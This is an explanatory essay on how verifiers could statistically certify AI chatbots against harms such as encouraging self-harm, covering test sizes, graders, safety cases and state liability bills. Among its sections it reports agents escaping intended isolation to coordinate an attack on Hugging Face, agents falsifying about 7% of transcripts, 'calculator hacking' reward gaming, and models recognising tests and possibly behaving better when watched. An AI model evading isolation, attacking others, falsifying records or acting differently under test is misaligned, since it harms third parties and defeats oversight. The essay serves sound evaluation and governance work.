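The verifier needs the fewest conversations if it checks each one for all twelve harms. If 2,995 randomly chosen conversations contain none of the harms, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of all conversations contain any of them, so the rate of each harm must also be below 0.1%. Testing for twelve harms this way takes no more conversations than testing for one harm, although grading takes longer.

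*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI that used a shared sample of this kind. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations after OpenAI had removed identifying details, had a new model write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

Sharing a sample works poorly for a harm that arises only in unusual conversations. The self-harm limit applies only to conversations with a disclosure. If one conversation in 500 includes a disclosure (an invented figure), a random sample of 2,995 conversations would contain about six, and the verifier would need about 1.5 million conversations to find 2,995. The verifier would do better to write self-harm scenarios and use the shared sample for harms that can occur in any conversation, such as privacy leaks.

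Correlated risks can also need less testing. If the same role-playing trick defeats a chatbot's safeguards against several harms, a test for one harm provides evidence about the others. However, the verifier has to show that the correlation is strong enough. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on many benchmarks from its scores on a few. Given five known scores for GPT-4.1, the typical error in predicting the others was 3.3 points. That is accurate enough to roughly compare models' abilities, but the error is 33 times the 0.1% limit.

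Correlation between safeguards can increase the amount of testing needed. A company might run 299 tests without a failure on its model, and another 299 on the filter that checks the model's replies, showing that each fails less than 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail together less than 0.01% of the time, which would take about 30,000 tests to show directly. *R-BED* rejects this multiplication unless there is evidence that the failures are independent. Without that evidence, the joint failure rate could be as high as 1%, because slang that confuses the model may also confuse the filter.

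### When the formula fails

Test developers often write a modest number of scenarios and then vary the wording, so the tests are not independent. Kaur recommends dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. For example, 3,000 tests made up of 120 scenarios in 25 versions each, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 880 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. This adjustment is approximate, but it shows why a verifier should report the number of scenarios as well as the number of tests.

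Tests of AI agents can interfere with one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on separate hacking exercises found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A verifier could not have treated these runs as 1,200 independent trials or assumed that every transcript was accurate.

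The bound on the failure rate applies only to conversations like those in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of real operating conditions. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Prompts that imitate attacks naturally differ from ordinary queries, so a low failure rate on them does not limit the failure rate in ordinary use.

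Williams and colleagues' simulation comes closer to ordinary use. OpenAI checked its forecasts after release, and most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training objective. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. To allow for a fivefold error, a verifier would have to show a rate below 0.02% in testing, which takes about 15,000 clean conversations. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it could miss a chatbot that gives in gradually to a persistent teenager.

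A user who wants to break a safeguard doesn't choose prompts at random. If one possible prompt in 1,000 works, an attacker can look for it, share it and use it repeatedly. Each message in an attack campaign depends on the reply to the last, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages.

A skilled campaign can still provide a lot of evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But the verifier needs to know the team's success rates, which requires trying the same attack on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes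 such a rate.

For very rare failures, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce the failure, then extrapolating to deployments with billions of queries. This could warn a developer about a failure that no feasible random test would find. The extrapolation is reliable only if the most dangerous real queries follow the same pattern as the tested ones, and a new kind of attack might not.

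**Graders.** An AI judge's mistakes change the share of conversations a verifier should expect it to flag. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the threshold from *α*, the limit on the true rate of harm, to FPR + (TPR − FPR)*α*, where TPR is the share of harmful replies the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe ones it wrongly flags. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% would flag about 1.09% of conversations with a chatbot exactly at the 0.1% limit, and 1% of those with a perfectly safe one.

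The verifier would need roughly 37,000 conversations to tell these two rates apart, even if it knew the judge's error rates exactly. Learning those error rates precisely enough would require people to label tens of thousands more. Feng and colleagues' method is more practical for looser limits, such as the 25% failure rate in their main example.

The example plan largely avoids the problem because clinicians check every flag, so a false alarm takes up their time but does not count as a failure. Missed failures still matter, because if the judge misses 20% of harmful conversations, the verifier needs about 3,740 clean results instead of 2,995.

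A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and transcripts of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation.

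A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior, and it may also recognize one without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the second point while comparing how often the Beam model mentioned testing in evaluations and in real use. That comparison can reveal unrealistic tests, but it can't show that a model is unaware of being tested. More tests of the same kind don't help, because a model that behaves well only when tested will pass 65,700 of them as easily as 250. Realistic tests are a better remedy. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, models showed signs of test awareness about as often as in real traffic.

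### Letting an authority set the limit

The calculations so far take the 0.1% limit as given. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set such limits before testing begins. The authority would fix an acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and a domain of perturbations, *ε*, which is the range of variation (such as glare or different phrasing) within which the system must keep working. The developer would then test the system and earn a certificate only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than *δ*. A common limit would keep verifiers from competing on leniency, which the Ohio and Virginia bills would allow.

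For the second stage, the developer uses two existing tools. The first, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a failure. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of photographs that the network classifies correctly. It then averages the results and adds a margin of error calculated with Hoeffding's inequality.

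Levy and Perl apply the scheme to automatic emergency braking. They take aviation's limit of one failure per billion operating hours and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise according to how often a car meets each condition. The developer would test whether the network still detects pedestrians under these conditions. This proof of concept sets out the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. Levy and Perl say full validation would require certifying a deployed system.

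The chosen limit makes the procedure look impractical. The developer would need about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> photographs just to bring Hoeffding's margin of error down to one in a billion at 99% confidence. The zero-failure formula would require 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure. RoMA needs far fewer copies of each photograph, but only because it relies on the curve about six standard deviations from its center, where a sample of a few thousand would contain no data to check it. The procedure also leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in the original photograph, and someone has to convert the failure rate per altered photograph into a rate per hour of driving.

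A chatbot is even harder to certify this way, because its replies have no single correct category and a conversation can go in any direction, whereas a photograph either contains a pedestrian or doesn't, and engineers can simulate how glare varies. Levy and Perl report that when researchers changed individual letters to imitate typing errors, language models' confidence scores often failed the test for a normal curve, so the statistical guarantee no longer held. In one comparison, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values, but an error that large exceeds the example plan's entire 0.1% limit.

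Levy and Perl suggest choosing a related set of changes for which the normal curve holds, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. For a companion chatbot, this choice would leave out the typing errors teenagers make. The scheme also excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar situations, and they list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. Their first stage could still work for chatbots if verifiers used other methods to test against the limit.

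### What the testing costs

METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a company's models. Two METR employees and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. This comes to about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for analyzing more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators reported that the agents were often unreliable and that they could not check all the agents' work. A more careful investigation would have needed much more staff time.

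The investigation had to reconstruct a complicated event, whereas a certifier can repeat a standard test. But *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) connects the cost of the investigation to the state's plans for verifiers, because OpenAI supplied the credits free. METR took no payment, but when a verifier cannot afford the work without its client's credits, the client can limit how much it examines. A law could require companies to provide the necessary access, rather than letting them grant or withhold it as a favor.

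The cost per record depends heavily on how closely someone examines it. Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to scan over 7 billion of its own logs in connection with the same incident, a fraction of a cent per log. Verifiers also have to protect their accounts. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that an intruder used METR's credits for three weeks without anyone noticing, partly because METR's ordinary work uses so much computing.

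Routine tests are much cheaper than investigations. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 21,730 tests of AI agents on tasks such as coding and customer service for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, the calculations above give the following costs for a limit of 0.1%, assuming no failures:

| What the certificate covers | Clean tests needed | Cost at $1.84 each |
|---|---|---|
| One harm | 2,995 | $5,500 |
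| Twelve harms, same conversations, must pass all | 2,995 | $5,500 |
| Twelve harms, separate tests, must pass all | 35,940 | $66,000 |
| Twelve harms, separate tests, any subset may pass | 65,736 | $121,000 |

Short chatbot conversations may cost less than this, while complex agent tasks can cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one model through a single software benchmark can cost over $2,200, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total for 242 agent evaluations at about $46,000. Both try to cut costs, the first by predicting a run's outcome and stopping it early, the second by using fewer tasks. These methods suit rankings of ability better than certificates for rare harms, because a run that looks safe halfway through may still fail at the end.

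Human grading can cost more than the computing. If a clinician earns $100 an hour and takes ten minutes to read a conversation (both invented figures), reading all 65,736 would cost about $1.1 million, compared with $50,000 for 2,995. If an AI judge screened the larger set first and wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations, the clinician would have to read only about 660 flagged conversations, at a cost of about $11,000, plus a sample of the conversations the judge passed.

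The verifier must also pay people to write scenarios, build the tests and investigate failures. Testing for twelve harms requires several kinds of expertise, so sharing conversations between tests does not remove these costs. A company that replaces its model every month may have to repeat most of the tests each time. Computing alone would then cost about $66,000 a year for one harm and $1.45 million for twelve with separate tests and joint confidence.

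## Judging whether a verification plan is adequate

An official has to decide whether a verifier's plan is adequate before the verifier can run such tests under a license. The bill in the Ohio General Assembly would let the attorney general license a verifier only if "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the systems it verifies keep at least one of the proposed risks at an acceptable level. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives sets nearly the same standard for catastrophic risk.

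No plan could meet either standard if "ensure" is taken literally, because a verifier examines only a sample of a chatbot's behavior, and a sample can't ensure anything about the rest. To license anyone, an official will have to read "adequate to ensure" as something closer to "gives good reason to expect", and neither text specifies how good the reason must be.

The phrase "every element" is more useful, because it means an applicant can't make up for a weak correction procedure with excellent tests. However, Ohio's required elements also include the applicant's plan for coordinating with federal and state authorities. Rejecting a good self-harm plan over a vague paragraph on coordination would protect nobody, so it makes sense for reviewers to be strictest about the elements where a weakness could let a harmful product through.

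Ohio's finding concerns systems *verified* under the plan, so a verifier can satisfy it by refusing to certify bad ones. But the FRONTIER Act's finding concerns models *assessed* by the verifier, and assessing a dangerous model doesn't make it safe. To meet that wording, a plan also needs a way to get developers to fix the problems the verifier identifies.

Under either text, the reviewer is predicting how often a system that exceeds the limit would get a certificate if the verifier followed the plan. The reviewer should start with how the harm comes about, because a plan that tests for the wrong thing is inadequate even if its statistics are good.

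### Are the routes to harm complete?

Ohio's bill lets the attorney general ask applicants for any information beyond the elements it lists. A good first request would be an explanation of how the system could cause the harm. For the companion chatbot, the reviewer would compare the applicant's list of ways the chatbot could lead to self-harm with published tests, complaints and lawsuits. If the applicant wants a license for one market segment, the attorney general must also consider that segment's characteristics. For companion chatbots, these include nightly conversations that continue for months.

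A second team could write its own list without seeing the first, and the overlap between the two lists could be used to estimate how many routes both teams missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose each team finds 20 routes and 16 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25 routes, and the teams have found 24 of them. If only 8 routes appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 50, and the teams would have found 32. The real number is probably higher than the estimate, since two teams of similar people tend to think of the same things.

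This check doesn't work for a plan to certify that a chatbot is "safe", because the list of possible harms is open-ended. The reviewer can judge only how the verifier searches for hazards.

### Does the metric track the harm?

Biology is an unusually good test of this question because researchers have both strong benchmark scores and a randomized trial. Suppose a plan names the risk that a model helps a novice produce a virus, and measures it by the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61% on this test, excluding questions it refused to answer, compared with 21.6% for experts. By this metric, the model seems to give better advice than most virologists.

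Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps people in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

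In the trial, four novices with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. Models had already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, so a verification plan that relied on those benchmarks would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped these novices finish the tasks.

The trial is weaker evidence that models have no effect than it may appear. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. For example,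 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognize bad answers or ask the right follow-up questions. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn more from watching someone handle cells than from reading about it.

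In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio and the research organization RAND reanalyzed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models advised more accurately. Because incorrect advice was one likely reason for the trial's result, the trial can't show that newer models are equally unhelpful. It also involved only novices and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

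But the newer benchmark scores don't show that novices would now succeed, either. Better advice removes one obstacle, but novices may also lack the manual skill for laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the study's tasks were entirely digital. A benchmark may therefore be a fairly good measure of help with planning but a poor measure of help at the laboratory bench.

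Another trial would be the best way to find out, but trials are slow. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomized trial in its field tested a model released 21 months earlier. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access, and OpenAI released the model four days later, so there would not have been time for eight weeks of laboratory work.

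A reviewer could still accept a very low score on a biology benchmark as decent evidence that a model can't help people much. Because a high score doesn't show how much a model would help, the plan should also require occasional trials with people. Between trials, it should treat any model that gives better advice than the last one tested as more dangerous until someone shows otherwise. Tests closer to real work would also help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. These tasks measure what an AI agent can do but don't test what a novice does with its answers.

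The self-harm plan requires a shorter inference from test results to harm, because a reply that encourages self-harm is already close to the harm. Nobody could run an experiment like Hong and colleagues' for a certificate of general safety, because there is no single outcome to compare between the two groups. A reviewer could ask whether companies with higher audit scores have fewer incidents of any kind, but companies that look harder for incidents also record more of them.

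### Is the threshold justified?

A reviewer can recognize a badly chosen limit on harmful replies, even though the right limit can't be derived from data. Two warning signs are a limit just above the failure rate of the applicant's first client and too few proposed tests to show that the limit is met. The reviewer can also multiply the limit by the number of disclosures expected in a year and ask the applicant to defend the resulting number of harmful replies.

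Under the FRONTIER Act, the reviewer has a harder job, because mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a model will produce $200 billion of benefits in a year and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, which makes the expected loss $100 billion, but fails at 3%, which makes it $300 billion. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance with any confidence. Even on the much narrower question of how much models helped novices with laboratory tasks, the results of an eight-week experiment were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than double the success rate.

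An adequate plan would show how its verdict changes under different assumptions, and state what the verifier will do if reasonable assumptions give opposite verdicts. It could replace the comparison of benefits and risks with a more practical limit, such as "no significant help to a trained team beyond public sources", but it would then have to explain why the benefits of a model within that limit outweigh its remaining risk.

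When a plan names no specific harm, its threshold is usually a phrase such as "in line with best practice". Reviewers can compare a company with its competitors, but if the whole industry is careless, the best company in it may still be dangerous.

### Would the plan fail a system known to be bad?

A reviewer can learn more by testing a plan than by reading it. The reviewer would give the applicant several chatbots, some with planted flaws, without revealing which ones are flawed. One might encourage self-harm only after 40 exchanges, and another only when a teenager writes in slang. A version that a company withdrew after complaints would also make a good test.

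If the applicant passes a bad chatbot, the plan needs work. If the applicant catches all ten, the result is encouraging, but by the zero-failure formula the plan could still miss up to 26% of such chatbots. The set must also include some good chatbots, because a verifier that failed everything would also catch every bad one.

Neither bill expressly requires such a trial, though Ohio's attorney general could probably require one by rule. The main difficulty is choosing realistic flaws. Applicants will catch an obviously cruel chatbot, but reviewers may learn little from that about whether the applicants would notice one that sounds kind while discouraging a teenager from telling anyone.

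Known-bad examples are harder to find for audits of general governance. Reviewers could give auditors a company's records from the year before a serious incident and see whether they object. But the incident may have happened despite good governance, and if the governance was bad, the records may not show it.

### Can the verifier get the evidence?

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the verifier write a *pre-evaluation plan* for each assessment. Besides the question, methods and evidence, the plan would identify the system version, its intended use, the people affected, and how the verifier will get access and for how long. The body that oversees verifiers would then judge whether the verifier's requests are proportionate, much as the EU's Digital Services Act requires researchers to show that they need the platform data they request. For the self-harm plan, requesting a random sample of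 minors' conversations that mention self-harm would probably be proportionate, but requesting every teenager's full history would not.

A company that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an impartial arbitration authority would make a binding decision. This would be a major change from Ohio's voluntary scheme, where a verifier that doesn't get the records can do little except refuse or withdraw its verification.

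The company may not have the records, either. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside software developer and could not give the state's auditors complete and timely data. A small companion-app company that rents its model from a large developer could be in the same position. The reviewer should ask whether the plan includes access to the developer as well as the app company.

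When evidence is missing, Kalkar and colleagues would have the verifier report what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. But a verifier that wants to keep a client might choose "insufficient evidence" over "fail". An adequate plan would state in advance which missing records lead to a finding of insufficient evidence, and would require the verifier to publish that finding and withhold the certificate until the company supplies the records.

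With no named harm, almost any record might be relevant, so a company can more easily call a request excessive. The verifier also has trouble showing that a particular missing record matters.

### What follows a failure?

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the verifier describe each serious deficiency and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. The company could dispute a finding before a panel of verifiers who took no part in the original assessment. Unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

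The reviewer also needs to check how often a company may retake the test. A chatbot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test designed for 95% confidence. If the company can take five fresh tests and keep the best result, the chance rises to 23%. The plan could require evidence of a real change to the chatbot before each new attempt, or a larger test each time.

When a company fails an audit of its general governance, it often resolves the failure by correcting a document. If the auditors find that nobody reviews complaints, for example, the company can write a procedure and appoint a manager, and the auditors can close the finding. These changes may well help, but the auditors have no failure rate to measure again to check whether they did.

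### Setting out the argument in a safety case

A plan can have a good answer under every heading without explaining why those answers together make it adequate. Engineers who work on nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and aircraft often set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

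A safety case begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones, each of which needs evidence and an argument connecting that evidence to the claim. The writers also list *defeaters*, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if justified. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, such as a batch of harmful transcripts from real users. Others remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if a chatbot behaved well because it recognized the test, it might still be safe, but the test results would no longer be evidence of that.

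AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their models. For a verifier's license, the main claim would be slightly different: if a companion chatbot passes under this plan, it encourages self-harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in which a minor discloses self-harm. Part of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The test conversations resemble real ones | Comparison with real conversations; comments from teenagers | Teenagers in the most danger hint at self-harm in ways the scenarios lack |
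| The graders notice harmful replies | Share of planted harmful replies they catch | They miss replies that sound caring |
| Harmful conversations are rarer than the limit | Enough clean tests in the finished app | The chatbot recognizes tests and behaves better |
| The company sells the version that passed | Identifiers and spot checks | It switches to a cheaper setting without telling anyone |

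The reviewer can then go through the defeaters one at a time. For each, the applicant either gives evidence against it or admits that it remains and explains why the plan is still adequate. This is more demanding than checking that the application has a section on test methods. It also shows when several parts of a plan depend on the same assumption, such as the accuracy of one AI judge.

People can also complete a safety case as paperwork, without testing whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had been worthless as a safeguard because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. BAE Systems, which wrote it, left about 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed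 the work without reading it properly. Applicants for a verifier's license will also want to reach a favorable conclusion, so a regulator should pay somebody else to look for defeaters.

A safety case for the claim "this chatbot is safe" would need an argument addressing every harm anyone could name. Its writers would have to end the list somewhere, and any harm they left out would be a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the claim.

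### Assurance levels and protection profiles

A regulator could specify how thoroughly the verifier must look, instead of asking whether a plan covers the right harm. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of the leading AI companies, proposes four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks and relies on API access to the system and a little non-public information. Level 2 takes months and adds interviews with staff, extensive internal documents and partial access to the system's internals. At level 3, auditors work with the company for several years, have full access to the model's internals, and may examine any area of concern. Auditors can be more confident in their conclusions at each higher level, including the fourth.

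The right level of verification depends on the harm. A few weeks of testing might be enough to measure how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, because the evidence is in its replies. It would not be enough to show that a model won't evade its developer's control, because a model capable of that might behave well during a short test. But a higher level can't make up for leaving a harm out of the plan. For example, auditors could spend three years inside a company investigating cyberattack risks and never test whether its chatbot encourages self-harm.

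Computer security has faced a version of this problem. Since the late 1990s, governments have used an international standard called the Common Criteria to evaluate products such as operating systems and firewalls. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels indicate how rigorously a laboratory examined a product, not which threats the product resists. Vendors could largely choose those threats by writing their own security claims, so two firewalls at level 4 might have passed quite different evaluations.

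Windows 2000 earned Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4) in 2002 under requirements that assumed its users were well managed and not hostile. But many buyers connected it to the internet, which exposed it to hostile users. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro complained in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003) that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to document convincingly that its product met inadequate requirements.

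From about 2009, the American program, which the National Security Agency runs, moved away from these levels and instead required products to meet *protection profiles*. A profile covers one type of product, such as a firewall or a mobile device, and lists the threats to it, the protections it needs and the tests that laboratories must perform. Officials wanted results that buyers could compare and that didn't depend on which laboratory a vendor hired. They also wanted faster evaluations, because the higher levels required so much documentation that a product could be out of date before it passed.

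Critics had some good objections. A new kind of product could not get an American certificate until somebody wrote a profile for it. Vendors that had paid for high levels lost a selling point. Some specialists argued that the profiles were too shallow, because a laboratory following a fixed list of tests may do little of the open-ended searching that the higher levels required. European programs kept those levels for products such as smart cards, where skilled attackers have strong reasons to break in.

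For AI, a state could write a profile for companion chatbots used by minors that specifies the harms, limits and minimum tests. Officials would then debate the definition of a harmful reply only once, instead of in every application. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce a related power to set minimum requirements for assessments. A profile could also specify an assurance level, which would set how thoroughly to test for the harms. The American experience also suggests keeping a route for products that no profile fits, and giving testers some time to try tests the profile doesn't list.

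### How reliable are the reviewers?

Even with a good profile, people have to judge whether a plan's evidence is convincing. Ohio's attorney general could delegate licensing to an advisory council, whose members could not work for AI companies or directly own shares in them. At least one member would represent civil society. Members would need the skills to evaluate plans, and they would set the standards for doing so. A majority of the council would be a quorum, and a majority of that quorum could decide, so three people could approve a license on a council of nine.

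Nobody seems to have studied how reviewers judge verification plans yet, but a study of AI safety research proposals comes fairly close. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose to 68% only when Baig and colleagues kept just the judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. For their final set of 92 pairs, they also required that this researcher's scores for the two proposals differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers then agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the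 time. A regulator could not filter its cases this way, because it has to decide on applications even when its reviewers are unsure.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. The researchers were judging which proposal was more valuable, which is more a matter of taste than whether a plan would catch a planted flaw. They also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE*, who doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. An official might spend weeks on a plan. Still, the psychiatrists who rated chatbots' mental-health replies also disagreed a great deal, so extra time and expertise may not produce a consensus.

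AI models did worse than the researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models Baig and colleagues tested, matching the preferred choice 60% of the time. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance. So the models' progress in other fields had not carried over to this kind of judgment.

The models also relied too much on how well a proposal answered the question in its prompt, even though the instructions warned against this. An AI reviewer might similarly favor a plan because it has a neat section for every item in the statute. It might also approve almost every plan. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models judge research proposals, some of them methodologically unsound. On a subset that experts had labeled, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter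 of the sound ones.

Regulators can use AI models to find missing elements in a plan or check its calculations, but people should make the final decision for now. Several reviewers should score each plan separately before they discuss it, so that the first confident speaker doesn't sway the others. The regulator could occasionally test how reliable its reviewers are by sending the same plan to two panels or by sending them an unannounced test plan with a serious flaw. Ohio's council would have to record its reasons for granting or refusing a license, which would make it easier to notice when it had treated similar plans differently.

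## Liability, updates and revocation after certification

A certificate has its largest legal effect after an injury. It may help the company behind the chatbot win in court, and the verifier may lose its license because of the injury. Both outcomes depend on which harms the certificate covers and whether the chatbot has changed since the verifier tested it.

### What a certificate is worth in court

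A family that sues over a chatbot usually has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. The bill in the Ohio General Assembly would have the court presume that the company is not liable if three conditions hold. The system must have been verified by a licensed verifier when the injury occurred. The injury must have arisen from a risk that the verifier was licensed to check and did check. If the license is limited to a market segment, the system must belong to that segment.

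Where the presumption applies, it is hard to overcome. The family would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". It would have to show that the company acted recklessly or intentionally, misled the verifier, broke its promises to the verifier, failed a condition on which the verification was expressly based, concealed new risks or material changes, or ignored a required correction. It would also have to show that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury. Ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so a company that told its verifier everything and followed every instruction could win even if it did a mediocre job of protecting teenagers.

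A verifier could make its certificate expressly conditional on the chatbot staying below 1 harmful reply per 1,000 disclosures, which would give families another way to rebut the presumption. But families would still have difficulty proving causation. If the true rate was 2 per 1,000, about half of the harmful replies would have happened even if the company had met the limit, and nobody could tell whether a particular reply was one of them.

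The date of the injury also matters more than it should. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm in March, the company gets its certificate in May, and the teenager is injured in June. The company could claim the presumption, even though the verifier had not yet approved the chatbot when it gave the harmful replies. If the chatbot instead gave those replies while certified, but the certificate lapsed before the injury, the company would lose the presumption.

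Connecticut gives companies less legal protection. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute House Bill No. 5222* (2026), a company can present its verification as evidence only in a private suit over personal injury or property damage, and only as far as the suit concerns a harm or risk within the scope the state approved. The law creates no presumption in the company's favor. If the state sues the company, the evidence is inadmissible. A verifier in the pilot may also certify a hiring tool against discrimination, but the company would not be able to use that certificate as evidence in an ordinary discrimination suit, because the applicant is not claiming personal injury or property damage.

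A Connecticut company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled its verifier or skipped a required correction. The law's clumsy wording makes the whole provision inapplicable to such a company, which would also lift the ban on using the evidence against the state. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research more sensibly reads it as making the evidence inadmissible. On that reading, a judge may have to decide whether the company was reckless before letting the jury hear about the certificate, even though the jury has to answer much the same question.

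California's enacted law, as shown on GovBuddy, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. This applies even if the audit did not concern the harm in dispute or the company did not pass it. A company could therefore offer a cybersecurity audit as evidence in a self-harm case, although a judge might exclude it as misleading. A family suing the company could offer an audit with bad findings. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The provision may have little effect at first because the state agency has until 2028 to identify the standards.

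An earlier version of the bill would have protected companies much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes the March 2025 text, which made certification a defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct, regardless of which harms the certifier had examined. The defense covered developers, the companies that deployed their systems, and end users.

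The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but deploys it anyway, and a pedestrian is killed. The family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer. The same would have been true for the family of someone encouraged to commit suicide by a certified chatbot. The committee also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself.

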